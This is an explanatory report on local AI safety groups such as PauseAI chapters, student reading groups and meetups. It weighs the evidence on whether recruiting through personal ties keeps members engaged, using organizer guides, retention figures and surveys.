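# Local AI safety groups and relational organizing: do personal ties keep people engaged?

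## Local AI safety groups and organizing through personal ties

A local AI safety group is a group of people from one town, city or campus who meet repeatedly to campaign, study or socialize around the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Some leaders believe that people join and stay because of people they know in the group, and they plan their work accordingly.

People generally join these groups because they worry that a few companies are racing to build systems more capable than humans, and that nobody yet knows how to keep such systems under control. PauseAI Global (2026), the coordinating body of an international campaign network founded in 2023, therefore asks for a pause on developing the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards exist. Critics usually object that a country that pauses will lose to one that does not, especially China. Da Rui and Fournes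 (2026), in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a post written for PauseAI, reply that they want a treaty and would not support a halt by one side.

People disagree about whether governments could enforce such a thing. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, an article for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) thinks the US government could do it fairly easily if it cared enough, because the work depends on a few thousand experts and on chips from a handful of factories. Wiblin also says that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet very important to them. If Wiblin is right, too few people care enough to do something, and local groups are one attempt to change that.

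### What the groups do

Campaign chapters are the most visible type. A chapter is a local or national group that formally belongs to a larger organization and uses its name. PauseAI Global reserves the word for groups that have shown they can run sustained campaigns, and calls informal gatherings under its banner local groups. Both fit the wider definition, since even the informal gatherings need approval from higher up in the organization. Campaigns vary considerably in how confrontational they are. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025), PauseAI mostly holds small protests outside company offices, Stop AI practices civil disobedience, and ControlAI lobbies legislators without holding demonstrations.

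PauseAI's guide for local organizers describes chapter meetings that last about an hour and take place weekly to monthly. Members report on what they have done, discuss priorities, and each name something they will do before the next meeting. Between meetings, they may run a campus stall, spend an evening writing letters to Congress, screen a documentary or hold a protest. PauseAI also urges organizers to hold potlucks, game nights and drinks because it believes stronger bonds among volunteers make the group more effective in the long run.

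Ordinary members decide how much time to give. The guide's sample table of roles, which include a media coordinator and an events planner, leaves the column for hours per week blank. Leaders are expected to do more. In April 2025, PauseAI US, a separate organization with its own leadership, advertised for local leaders willing to give 5 to 10 hours a week. The duties in its *Local Group Leader* listing include recruiting volunteers, lobbying officials, gathering signatures and getting to know the local press.

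Some related groups hold similar evenings but have different demands. Pull The Plug, a British group, wants democratic regulation of AI because of present harms such as surveillance and misinformation. It invited its London members to make placards over food on 2 December 2026, three days before a march.

Student and city study groups exist mainly to teach. At the University of Virginia, the Virginia AI Security Initiative opened the autumn of 2026 with an interest meeting over dinner, then took applications for introductory "fellowships" in AI safety and AI policy. A fellowship is usually a short course in which a small cohort does set readings and meets each week to discuss them. In term time, a month includes about four discussions and the homework for them, with perhaps a talk or a social. In *We want to run AI safety events for you!* (andrewxcai, Sefika and colleagues, 2026), four undergraduate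 organizers offer to run retreats, workshops and hackathons for other organizations. Their record includes founding the groups at UC San Diego and Vanderbilt.

A study group asks for an application, steady attendance and some reading, but not necessarily any political commitment. Its members also graduate, and the Virginia group openly aims to connect them with mentors and careers in the field, so a departure can mean that the group has succeeded. Retention is therefore harder to interpret for a student group than for a campaign chapter.

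Informal meetups require the least commitment. The LessWrong post *Best way to start a local group* describes a would-be organizer who applied to start a PauseAI US chapter, heard nothing for over a month, and set up a local coffee meetup on an events site in the meantime. Such a group may meet for just one morning a month in a café, and members only have to turn up. Meetups and chapters overlap, since PauseAI's start-up plan for new groups includes a monthly social in a pub or café alongside a signature target and a first campaign action.

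### Relational organizing and its history

Relational organizing means recruiting and developing participants through personal relationships instead of advertising or contact with strangers. These relationships may already exist, as between old friends, or an organizer may build them on purpose. Sociologists call a close relationship with frequent contact a strong tie and an acquaintance a weak tie.

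People practiced relational organizing long before it had that name. In the 1940s, Ella Baker traveled the American South for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, staying with local members, building up branches and training people there to lead them. In 1960 she brought together students holding sit-ins at segregated lunch counters. That meeting led to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which worked in much the same way. Baker distrusted movements that depended on one famous leader, so she tried to develop many leaders among ordinary people.

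Saul Alinsky organized in Chicago's neighborhoods and founded the Industrial Areas Foundation in 1940. Its organizers looked for the people whom others already listened to in parishes, unions and clubs, and brought those institutions together to bargain as one group. Alinsky's successors made the one-to-one meeting the core of the foundation's training. In this planned conversation, the organizer mostly listens to learn a person's motives, then ends by asking them to take on a role.

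Marshall Ganz brought both traditions together. He left Harvard in 1964 to work in the Mississippi civil rights movement, spent 16 years with Cesar Chavez's farm workers' union, and later taught organizing at Harvard. For Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign, he helped design a training program that used one-to-one meetings and gatherings in people's homes to organize volunteers into local teams with real responsibilities.

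Recent US campaigns do some of this organizing through phone apps. MoveOn's *Organizing 101*, a guide from a progressive campaign group, lists apps such as Reach and OutVote, which help volunteers message people they know and track whom they have contacted. The guide also recommends vote tripling, in which a supporter promises to remind three friends to vote. MoveOn credits the Analyst Institute and the Vote Tripling Project with the finding that outreach through acquaintances works better than methods like knocking on doors, but gives no figures.

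Friend-to-friend apps changed the meaning of "relational organizing" somewhat. Baker, the Industrial Areas Foundation and Ganz used conversation to build new relationships and then to develop the other person into a leader. The apps rely on existing friendships, and often the only goal is to get a friend to vote. Evidence that a text from a friend raises turnout on election day is therefore of little use for predicting whether a one-to-one meeting with a stranger will keep that person in a group for a year.

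Organizing is usually contrasted with mobilizing, which means getting many people to take a single action, such as signing or marching, without trying to change their skills or ties. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, held on 20 October 2026, is a clear example of mobilizing. Visitors to its website could sign the demand, find a nearby walkout or host one. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covered the protest there. A local group could recruit from the people who came, but that would be a separate task.

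Recruiting people through friends does not always count as organizing. MoveOn uses the phrase "relational mobilizing" for personal requests that aim at quick numbers, and warns that people recruited this way may act once and go no further. *Memo* (Grace, 2026) proposes a membership group called Firebell, which is a borderline case between mobilizing and organizing. Members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency, then spread the word at dinners, in letters to friends and at Thanksgiving, possibly with leaderboards showing who recruited whom. They would have a private forum and guides, but their main task would be to enlist more members.

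MoveOn itself says that organizing is slower and takes more effort. This matters more than usual for AI campaigners. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a roundup of grassroots AI safety groups, Gates (2026) judges that the window for slowing AI is probably short. If so, a method that takes several years to work may work too late, however well it keeps people engaged.

### One recruit, step by step

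Suppose Ruth, a hospital pharmacist in Leeds, reads about AI and finds it alarming. Her colleague Dan, who has been going to a PauseAI group since spring, tells her that the group is meeting at the library tomorrow at seven and asks whether she would like to come with him. PauseAI's guide recommends this sort of request, with a specific time and place, and advises new organizers that their best volunteers will often be people they already know.

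Nine people are at the library. They go round the table with their news, plan an evening of writing to members of Parliament, and move to a pub, where Ruth discovers that the woman next to her also sings in a choir. The following week the organizer, Helen, meets Ruth for coffee. Helen asks what worries her, what she is good at and how much time she has. Ruth hates the thought of speaking at a protest but runs staff rotas for a living. So Helen asks her to book the room for the letter-writing evening and to greet anyone new, and Ruth agrees. (PauseAI does something similar with volunteers who sign up online: someone from its onboarding team invites them to a one-to-one call and asks them to act in a local group, start one or join a project team.)

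The letter evening goes well enough. Two months later Helen asks Ruth if she knows anyone who might come, and Ruth brings her brother-in-law. Ruth now has a task, and people would notice if she dropped it. She also has two or three friends in the group, and her brother-in-law is there because of her.

Ruth is still coming the following spring, but Dan, Helen and the choir may not be why. Dan chose her from his forty colleagues because she kept bringing up AI over lunch. Someone that worried might have found the group online and stayed just as long. This would be a selection effect, a difference that arises because different kinds of people joined or made friends, not because the ties changed anyone. A group's own records can rarely rule it out, since they seldom cover people as worried as Ruth whom nobody invited.

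### PauseAI's argument from movement research

PauseAI has made the most explicit case that research on earlier movements supports this way of working, in a post by da Rui and Fournes. The post is also a fundraising appeal, which is a reason to check it but not to dismiss it. Its case rests on three claims.

Da Rui and Fournes first argue that people join through people they know, citing David Snow and colleagues on recruitment to movements and Doug McAdam on volunteers for a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi. They add two qualifications that summaries tend to omit. One is that some ties discourage a person from joining, as when colleagues find the subject embarrassing, so the balance of ties matters. The other is that the type of action matters. Signing a petition can spread through weak ties and broad publicity, but they draw on Damon Centola's work to argue that taking a public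 stand that demands a lot of people is a complex contagion, meaning a behavior that people adopt only after several of their contacts have. If so, Dan's invitation might get Ruth to one meeting, but getting her to a protest would take Dan, Helen and the choir singer together.

The second claim is that personal ties and real responsibility keep people involved. Da Rui and Fournes write that recruits tend to stay because the organization gives them ownership of clearly bounded work and tries to send them home from each meeting more capable and better connected. They cite no study for this and don't say how many recruits stay. The claim also combines two possible causes. Ruth has friends in the group and is responsible for booking rooms, and either might be enough to keep her there. Knowing which matters more would help an organizer decide whether to plan more potlucks or hand out more jobs.

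The third is that trained organizers train others, which da Rui and Fournes call recursive organizing and trace to Ella Baker. They cite Hahrie Han's research on civic associations to argue that developing members' abilities builds longer-lasting power than getting them to turn out once. In a comment on the post, a volunteer from PauseAI Australia described working without such training, spending about six hours on a first cold email to a politician and then having a meeting with a staffer that went badly. Newer volunteers there get sample emails and can bring someone experienced to meetings.

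The number of organizers grows if each one trains, on average, more than one successor before quitting, and shrinks if the average is below one. The third claim therefore depends on the second, because an organizer who leaves after four months has little time to train anyone. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that losing one or two main volunteers has sometimes ended a young group.

### Joining, staying and political influence

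All three claims are about who joins and who stays. Joining and staying are easy to confuse with each other, and neither is the same as political influence.

Studying whether people stay involved after joining requires defining who counts as an active member. An active member is someone who did something for the group in a stated recent period, such as the past three months, rather than someone who is only on its mailing list or chat server. Retention is the percentage of people who joined at a given time who are still active after a stated period. For example, if 20 people joined in January and 6 of them are active in July, six-month retention is 30 percent.

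A group's size doesn't show either figure. A chapter with 30 active members in January and 30 in July may have kept all of them or replaced every one. PauseAI's guide recommends continuous recruitment to replace volunteers who lose interest, and a chapter that follows it can look stable while few people stay long.

Retention in one group is also narrower than sustained engagement, which means taking part repeatedly over months or years in the same group or cause. If Ruth leaves the Leeds group to work on AI policy for a member of Parliament, she is still engaged in the cause, even though the group has lost a member.

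Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians respond to numbers and visible commitment. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. Small efforts sometimes get a hearing too, though that is still some way short of changing a vote. The Australian volunteer also mentioned a Tasmanian whose single letter was enough for an MP to offer a meeting. *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* describes a coalition in Pittsburgh whose founder expected to need at least fifteen member organizations before anyone took it seriously. At the first meeting with a legislative assistant, the founder found that a handful gave it reasonable credibility.

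Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that people commit to specific demands and feel betrayed when leaders change them, while useful AI policy will have to keep changing. On that view, a movement with very loyal members could get stuck with a demand that no longer makes sense.

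## What pause campaigns report about their local chapters

PauseAI has little to report about how long volunteers stayed in its early years, because it had no way of counting how many people took part in its campaigns until about the start of 2026. It then began using Activoice, a tool for sending personalized emails to politicians, and started setting up a database to log its contacts with people and their replies. It has published more about sign-ups, events and new groups, along with detailed advice for the people who run them.

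### Advice to local organizers

In its guide, PauseAI advises new organizers to start by opening a chat group, adding it to the list on PauseAI's Discord server and looking for a partner, because organizing with someone else is easier and more fun. It then advises them to write a campaign plan, preferably with numerical targets such as a team of 10 volunteers, 50 letters to congressional offices and 3 articles in local news outlets. None of the suggested targets measures how many volunteers stay involved over time.

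Organizers can find volunteers in several ways, including social media pages, leaflets, talks to other campaign groups and emails to professors. PauseAI prefers friends, classmates and coworkers because they tend to share the organizer's interests and because a good group has a strong social side. It advises organizers who can't get a group going to approach everyone they know who might be interested, and to ask those people who else to try.

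The first reason describes a selection effect, since a stranger with the same interests would do just as well. Only in the second does the friendship itself help keep people involved. PauseAI doesn't try to separate the two, and the difference may not matter much to an organizer who just needs to fill a small meeting that week.

Organizers also have to recruit strangers. They can talk to dozens of people in a few hours by running a stall or handing out leaflets. PauseAI suggests approaching climate groups, labor organizations and local chapters of effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people concerned about AI risk came from it. PauseAI also warns that a surprising number of newcomers give up before meeting anyone because they have a street address but can't find the table inside the building.

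In the guide, PauseAI also asks organizers to meet one-to-one with each new volunteer early on. If the volunteer still has no clear job after that, PauseAI recommends another meeting and a follow-up plan, perhaps with a quick text in between to see how things are going. It says events should include some unstructured time for people to talk.

PauseAI also gives advice for when a group "fizzles out." It says volunteers may lose motivation, dislike the work or discover that volunteering isn't for them. It considers some of this inevitable but thinks organizers can prevent much of it. It advises them to give volunteers a real say in decisions, do enjoyable things together, match people to tasks they like, and keep recruiting all year. Of these, only doing enjoyable things together is mainly about friendship. PauseAI gives no figures on whether groups that follow this advice last longer.

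PauseAI UK says that the social events it held throughout 2025 strengthened the sense of community that keeps people active for months and years. One was a London party in September for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The organizers know their volunteers and may well be right, but the people who go to such a party are probably already among the keenest, so they might have stayed active without it.

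National groups recruit somewhat differently. PauseAI advises founders of these groups to look for people in effective altruism and AI safety groups, then hold a launch event. The founder rents a good venue a few months ahead and invites speakers, journalists and potential volunteers, and PauseAI reimburses the costs. Maxime Fournes, who now runs PauseAI, launched the French group this way. It has since become PauseAI's most developed chapter, so at least one successful chapter began partly with a public event.

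### Starting a local group in Germany

PauseAI Germany has a set procedure for starting local groups, beginning with one person in a city, either an existing volunteer or someone found through contacts in effective altruism and AI safety circles. A full-time volunteer who looks after all the local groups plans a first event with this person and anyone else nearby, then travels to the city to help hand out flyers and publicize the event online before the group holds it.

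After that, the new group joins a monthly call with the other local groups, and the national chapter adds it to a table of performance indicators. Groups can ask the national chapter for discussion topics and actions for their meetings. Many prefer to try their own ideas, and the chapter repeats the successful ones elsewhere.

The national chapter also makes sure that a group can carry on if its leader has to leave, a sensible precaution because PauseAI has already lost young groups when their leaders left. PauseAI doesn't explain how the chapter does this, but the rest of the procedure would help. A successor would inherit contacts in other cities, ready-made activities for meetings, and an experienced person to call, none of which they would have if they had dealt only with the departing leader.

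The groups depend heavily on a single full-time volunteer, whose departure would affect all of them at once. PauseAI Germany gained another full-time organizer in early 2026, which should help. The German chapter may already have the data to calculate retention if the table of indicators includes attendance by named people, but not if it only records events held and leaflets handed out.

PauseAI UK waits longer than the German chapter to start a local group, until a city has enough enthusiastic volunteers. It gives each group three main activities: delivering a standard talk to different audiences, getting as many members as possible to meet their member of Parliament, and publicizing protests and arranging transport to them. Groups that start with more people may be more likely to survive someone leaving. Neither chapter has published a survival rate, and a higher rate in Britain wouldn't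 show that waiting works better, because groups there also start in the cities where interest is highest.

Under PauseAI Global's charter, dated 26 March 2026, a local group can appear on the website once it is approved. A group that has stopped meeting could easily still be listed months later.

### Growth in members and groups

PauseAI began in May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma set up a Discord server and started recruiting people online for weekly calls. Individual volunteers then started groups in their own countries, most of them with no campaigning experience. By September 2025, PauseAI reported chapters in 13 countries and over 600 members, and over 700 people had signed its statement calling for a treaty. In June 2026, it reported more than 15 national groups and about 200 volunteer applications a month.

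PauseAI would have grown from 600 members to 2,400 if 200 people had applied in each of the nine months from October to June and all of them had joined and stayed. It didn't give a June membership figure on the same basis, so outsiders can't compare that total with the actual one. It said newcomers were arriving faster than the federation could take them in, although some chapters had room. Some applicants may therefore have waited a long time for a conversation with anyone, or never had one, and a campaign that depends on personal contact will struggle if it has too few people to make that contact.

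PauseAI also says that its early volunteers ran their first campaigns and then trained a second and third generation, some of whom founded national chapters or were already running them. This is probably its best evidence that volunteers stay, since some must have remained long enough to learn the work and teach it to others. But PauseAI doesn't say how many did, and it doesn't mention volunteers who left early.

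The French chapter has the most substantial record. By June 2026 it had more than a hundred paying members, its own employees and ten local groups launched since December. In a campaign about AI and jobs, it ran a public survey that *Le Monde* shared with its readers, held demonstrations in three cities at once and brought in six partner organizations. It estimates that supporters sent over 1,000 emails to decision-makers. It also collected pledges on AI safety from candidates in the municipal elections.

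A hundred paying members are stronger evidence of engagement than a thousand people who once clicked a button, since a subscription is at least a small continuing commitment. But some members may pay every year and never come to a meeting. France also had advantages besides friendly local groups. Fournes worked on PauseAI full-time and unpaid for two years, mostly building the French chapter. In September 2025, after receiving money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, PauseAI advertised paid jobs leading the French and British chapters. Having a capable person work full-time may explain much of the growth.

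PauseAI UK also had a leader who spent most of their working time on the chapter. Around spring 2025, that organizer was running it more or less alone. A year later the chapter had a deputy director and several volunteers with substantial responsibilities, some of whom were launching local groups. Its protests had grown too, doubling roughly every seven months by its own estimate.

### Conferences and the London march

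PauseAI's conferences, called PauseCons, are its most concentrated attempt to create ties between volunteers. The first brought between 50 and 60 people to London in June 2025 for talks, training, leafleting and a protest. Some had already met politicians and run a small organization for months, while others still felt awkward talking to their families about AI. PauseAI offered accommodation to people who traveled to the next one, in Brussels.

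After the London conference, the German group went home and organized a statement that 152 professors eventually signed. Another participant, Didier Coeurnelle, was so enthusiastic that he initiated and funded the Brussels conference, which about 80 people from 15 countries attended in February 2026. Within weeks, participants in Brussels had founded PauseAI Belgium, launched what PauseAI describes as the year's largest AI safety events in Czechia, and begun a project with volunteer lawyers to explore lawsuits over government negligence.

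The conferences probably contributed to these projects, since people who had been working alone met others with the same problem and learned how to do things. But anyone who gives up a weekend to travel to Brussels for training is already unusually committed, and might have founded a Belgian chapter anyway. PauseAI reports what the most active participants did next, but not what happened to everyone else. More informative evidence would include how many of the 80 attendees were still active in August, and whether they stayed active longer than volunteers who wanted to go but couldn't.

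The same month, around 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. PauseAI UK organized the march with Pull The Plug, which is mainly concerned with present harms from AI. The two groups were represented in about equal numbers, so PauseAI's share was perhaps 150 people. That was still a large increase for a chapter whose biggest protest a year earlier had drawn fewer than 50.

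PauseAI says that some participants who came out of concern about present harms supported a pause by the closing assembly. But agreeing with a demand at the end of an exciting afternoon doesn't commit anyone to attending the next meeting. The figure of 300 also doesn't show how many participants had marched before.

Pull The Plug asked for slightly more information from people signing up for its next march, on 5 December 2026. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* has fields for a postcode and a preferred bloc, such as students, trade unionists or climate campaigners, and lets people offer to help with outreach, art or fundraising. An organizer could use those details to put a newcomer in touch with people nearby before the march and give the newcomer something to do afterward.

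### Money and the 2026 funding warnings

All of PauseAI's work from 2023 to June 2026 cost less than $600,000, or about $200,000 a year. Volunteers ran most of the national groups. In an earlier, undated roadmap, PauseAI reported that it had around €90,000 in the bank, had spent over €40,000 on small project grants, and that almost everyone worked for free.

By 2026 PauseAI UK had more staff to pay. PauseAI Global had been covering the chapter's costs of around £100,000 a year, but could do so only until the end of June. It wanted national chapters to become separate legal bodies and raise their own money. PauseAI Global itself expected to run out of money in October. It said it needed $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and hold two conferences, and about $1 million a year to grow as planned.

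Weeks before the June deadline, PauseAI UK's appeal had raised only about £5,000 from individual donors. It is unclear whether either organization raised the rest.

For Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, published on 29 October 2026, Ginnia Cheng interviewed Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who had put her degree at the University of Leicester on hold because she thought AI might cause human extinction within two years. Rehman had handed out leaflets, given public talks and helped organize an emergency protest after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic with a public warning. She said she still cries about the risk a few times a week, because she loves everyone and doesn't want the world to end. Fear seems to have been enough to get her started, though friends in the group may help her keep going.

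The wider funding problem remained a month later. In the roundup of 25 November, Gates described grassroots organizations as very underfunded compared with the rest of the field and thought they could use more money within weeks. Gates also thinks a shortage of money can make organizations too cautious to act even when they could be ambitious. The organizations wrote most of the roundup's entries about themselves, and nobody independently checked their claims. Gates is also personally involved in the movement, having founded one such group, Humans in Control, and worked full-time in grassroots advocacy.

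A funding crisis would be a useful test of PauseAI's ideas about personal ties. Local groups need very little money to meet in a library or a pub. Many should survive the loss of paid staff if friendship and local responsibility keep people involved, but if they depend mainly on headquarters staff to call them, pay for venues and suggest campaigns, they should start to disappear within months. PauseAI could learn a good deal by recording which groups are still meeting in January 2027, whatever happens to its finances.

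### PauseAI US

PauseAI US is independent of PauseAI Global, so its groups don't belong in PauseAI Global's totals. It divides its work into media, grassroots lobbying and local groups, and trains the volunteers who lead the groups.

The number of groups is uncertain. In a volunteer advertisement that was online in July 2025, PauseAI US said it had local groups in 9 cities and was adding more. By March 2026, it was active in 20 cities, according to the *Local Group Leader* listing. If both figures were accurate when they appeared, the number of cities roughly doubled. But being active in a city could mean holding a weekly meeting of fifteen people or having a single volunteer there. Neither advertisement gives the number of members, and the number of cities may well have changed since March.

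The advertisement that mentioned 9 cities listed a commitment of 5 to 15 hours a week for leaders. Even 5 hours is a lot for a volunteer with a job. Losing a leader is especially harmful to a chapter because other members may know each other mainly through that person.

PauseAI US has also offered students a more structured role, a summer internship with regular workshops and a fixed end date. These internships make retention harder to measure. An intern who goes back to university in September has finished what they agreed to do, and may start a group on campus. Counting them as a dropout would make the program look worse than it is. A fairer measure would be the share of interns who are doing anything about AI risk the following spring.

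### The walkout of 20 October 2026

Irreplaceable built a national presence much faster. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor union leaders founded the group, which launched in August 2026. On 20 October, according to KQED, activists rallied in 50 US cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. About two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

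The contrast between those two figures is a good reason not to judge a campaign by the number of places on its map. If every site had drawn two dozen people, the total would have been about 1,200, but San Francisco's turnout may have been unusually small or large, so this is not a reliable estimate. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that students there also planned to take part, but it was published two days before the walkout and so could not report how many did.

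Irreplaceable could move quickly because it had help from partners. Its website listed 22, including the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United, Women's March, Public Citizen, Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race, whose organizer Max Blair spoke at the San Francisco rally. Many of these organizations had members long before they took an interest in AI. Some people who walked out probably came with friends from a climate group or a union, so personal ties may have mattered a great deal even though Irreplaceable was only about two months old. Those ties would have formed in the older organizations, and members could follow those organizations to another issue.

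A partner might send a hundred members, forward an email or just lend its name, so the list of partners doesn't show whether Humans in Control or Stop the AI Race has local groups that meet between protests. The San Francisco crowd also had mixed concerns. One sign was about providing water for people instead of data centers, a cause someone could support without worrying about losing control of advanced AI.

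After protesters rallied against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that a broader base might be the field's only way to get what it wants. Relational organizing has some difficulty building a broader base because people's friends tend to resemble them. A group that begins among software engineers and effective altruists and grows by inviting friends could stay full of the same kinds of people. PauseAI's advice to visit unions and climate groups is one way around this, though newcomers who arrive from a union meeting will have fewer friends in the group.

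### Who the figures count

The published totals refer to people who have done very different things:

| Reported figure | Date | What a person had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Over 700 signers of PauseAI's statement | September 2025 | Add their name once |
| Over 600 PauseAI members | September 2025 | Not defined |
| About 200 PauseAI volunteer applications a month | June 2026 | Offer to help |
| Over 100 paying members of PauseAI France | June 2026 | Pay |
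| About 80 people at the Brussels conference | February 2026 | Travel and attend |
| About 300 people on the London march | February 2026 | Turn up for an afternoon |
| About two dozen people at OpenAI's office | October 2026 | Turn up for a rally |

None of these is a count of active members. Chat group sizes are even less reliable, because people who lose interest often don't leave. A WhatsApp group of 90 might contain 12 people who have been to a meeting since the summer. Activoice now counts the people who send emails, but someone could send one every month without knowing another member. That person is still contributing, so organizers would need to record emails separately from meeting attendance.

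To measure retention, PauseAI could take everyone who applied in one month, such as January 2026, and report how many had a one-to-one conversation, how many took some action within three months, and how many were still active in July and the following January. It would also need to record whether each person came through a friend, a protest or the website. If people who came through friends stayed longer, that would suggest personal ties help keep people engaged, though those people might have been keener to begin with.

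Some of the necessary records may already exist. Every member of PauseAI's federation is supposed to sign a code of conduct, and the signing date could serve as a joining date. PauseAI France could report how many paying members renew. PauseAI Germany could report how many groups it has started, how many still meet and how many kept meeting after a change of leader. These campaigns do not appear to have published such figures. The ten groups that PauseAI France launched between December 2025 and June 2026 would be an easy place to start, since the oldest are now about a year old.

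## What student groups and meetups report about who stays

Student groups generally know more than campaign chapters about who stays for the first two months, because their courses have a class list and a final session. Few have followed anyone for longer than a year. Most published accounts come from organizers whose groups were doing fairly well, so these accounts probably make student groups look more durable than they are.

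### From reading group to organizer

Most students start with an introductory reading group that lasts six to ten weeks. Those who finish can usually move on to a research project or a technical training group, and a few become organizers. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv estimate that fewer than 20 percent of the students who took Georgia Tech's course in 2024–25 became engaged members. The group ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students, so at most about 25 students became engaged members.

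Many students leave before the course ends. The figures below come from a later retrospective by the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, from *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), and from AI Safety Collab (2025), which supplies a shared course to local groups.

| Course | Share who stayed |
|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT, introductory, late 2022 | About 60 of 130 (46%) |
| Harvard and MIT, governance, late 2022 | 14 of 15 (93%) |
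| Georgia Tech, technical, 2025–26 | 50% |
| Georgia Tech, policy, 2025–26 | 85% |
| AI Safety Collab, rounds before August 2025 | 63% |

Organizers measured retention differently. Georgia Tech compared the size of its cohorts at the start and end, while the Harvard and MIT organizers counted who was still attending when they wrote their post. AI Safety Collab calls its figure a completion rate.

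The same Georgia Tech group ran both courses, and the policy course kept far more of its students than the technical course, even though 63 percent of the accepted policy students were online, compared with 38 percent of the technical students. The organizers plan to favor in-person cohorts because they find it easier to keep people engaged that way. But they were more selective about policy applicants in the autumn, and the technical readings may have been harder. Those differences could easily have outweighed any benefit of meeting in person.

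Students who finish a course need something to do next. At Georgia Tech, about 40 people joined groups that worked through a demanding technical curriculum, with mentoring on request. Only two still work with the Initiative, which has dropped the format. The organizers also sorted course graduates into project teams and mentored them, but expect only two of the six projects to produce anything publishable. They encouraged graduates to try short research sprints and offered to help them approach outside mentors, but nobody went on to do a project independently. The organizers aren't sure this needs fixing, because people will need to be self-starters to contribute to the field anyway.

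They are more enthusiastic about one-to-one meetings, and hold about four a week with new people. Yixiong had dinner with Parv and made Parv an organizer over the following week. Parv is now chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models. The dinner may well have mattered, but the group deliberately spends its time on the people it finds most promising. It also reports that almost everyone likely to work in the field long-term showed interest early, so many of them might have stayed without the extra attention.

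### The University of British Columbia

In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe founding a group in Vancouver in 2024–25, their final undergraduate year. They hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety. More than 50 people came to the launch event, about 50 took part in the programs, and over 150 joined the group's Slack.

For the introductory course, small groups met on campus for two hours a week. They ate a free dinner, read silently for about an hour and then talked. There was no homework. In the first term, 58 people applied and the organizers accepted 32. In the second term, 26 applied, which Lucy and Josh say is a normal drop.

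The organizers of one university course believe it kept more people than similar courses elsewhere, and they suspect the reason is its free meals, which few clubs at the university offer. A seven-week technical course that met for four hours every Thursday evening also had little dropout, which its facilitator credited to luck and food. None of them mentioned friendship, though eating together every week probably helps people make friends.

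Students were less willing to take on more work. The organizers offered an optional project during reading break, but nobody did it. They held a small hackathon in the week before final exams, and two people came. Only one participant from the first term wanted to lead a reading group in the second.

Lucy and Josh also ran an anonymous survey in the first term, asking students how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. On a five-point scale, the mean rose from 3.41 in the first session to 3.69 in the seventh, while the median stayed at 3.5. This small increase could be a selection effect, because 22 people answered the first time and only 16 the second. If the six who didn't answer again had averaged about 2.7 in the first session, the mean would have risen by that much without anyone changing their mind.

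About seven former participants now work in AI safety, and Josh guesses that the group contributed to at least some of those decisions. Josh had expected more, hoping that hearing strong arguments would be enough to lead many students into the field. An earlier post, *AI Safety University Groups*, had similarly claimed that such reading groups could make participants more likely to work on AI safety. Josh now suspects that these careers seem out of reach in a city with no major AI safety organization, and that people often need months or years to absorb the arguments.

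The founders' successors plan to hold regular one-to-one meetings and monthly dinners with people in Vancouver who work in the field. This might help with both problems, since students would get to know someone in the field and hear the arguments more than once.

The group had also advertised itself as covering everything from deepfakes to extinction. Most members turned out to care mainly about present-day harms and wanted to discuss those, which wasn't why Lucy and Josh had started it. Keeping all of them would have kept attendance high but made it harder to run the group Lucy and Josh had in mind.

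### Friends and offices at Harvard and MIT

The Harvard and MIT groups come closer to testing the effect of personal ties, because organizers ran similar programs at two neighboring universities and got different results. In three months the groups grew from about 15 students reading papers together to two large organizations. Over 230 people applied for the introductory course.

The organizers recruited partly through friends. They asked well-connected students in advanced mathematics and computer science classes, many of whom knew each other from doing problem sets together, to recommend the course to their peers, especially by direct message. The organizers thought this worked well, but didn't report how many participants came through a friend or whether those people stayed longer.

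MIT lost a significantly higher share of its participants than Harvard. The organizers suggested that fewer groups of friends had taken part together at MIT, which would fit the case for relational organizing. But they also pointed out that MIT's program started later in the term and that students there may dislike reading groups. Harvard had an office where people worked and socialized, while the MIT group met in scattered classrooms. The MIT group also offered little to its more experienced members until late in the term.

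With only two universities, which differed in many ways, nobody can say how much the friendships mattered. The effects of the office and the friendships are especially hard to separate, because the organizers believed the office led to many more interactions between members. If they were right, a small office could help create ties, though it would be expensive for most student groups.

The curriculum caused some of the losses at both universities. Many students' favorite readings were about how to work out what happens inside a neural network, but these came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many participants had left. The organizers planned to move technical material earlier. They could test this change easily, since they already gave different readings to different sections as an experiment.

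### What people in the field say influenced them

The best-known figure in favor of university groups comes from a 2023 survey by the funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal 2026) reports that the funder asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed relatively likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. The most common answer was a university group, named by 82 people (25 percent), followed by 80,000 Hours (20 percent).

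Bergal acknowledges that the funder found survey respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do this kind of outreach, and that people may have thought of its grantees because they knew who was asking. The answers also mostly reflect what influenced people between 2020 and 2022. Some of the university groups were also effective altruism groups, which covered AI alongside other causes.

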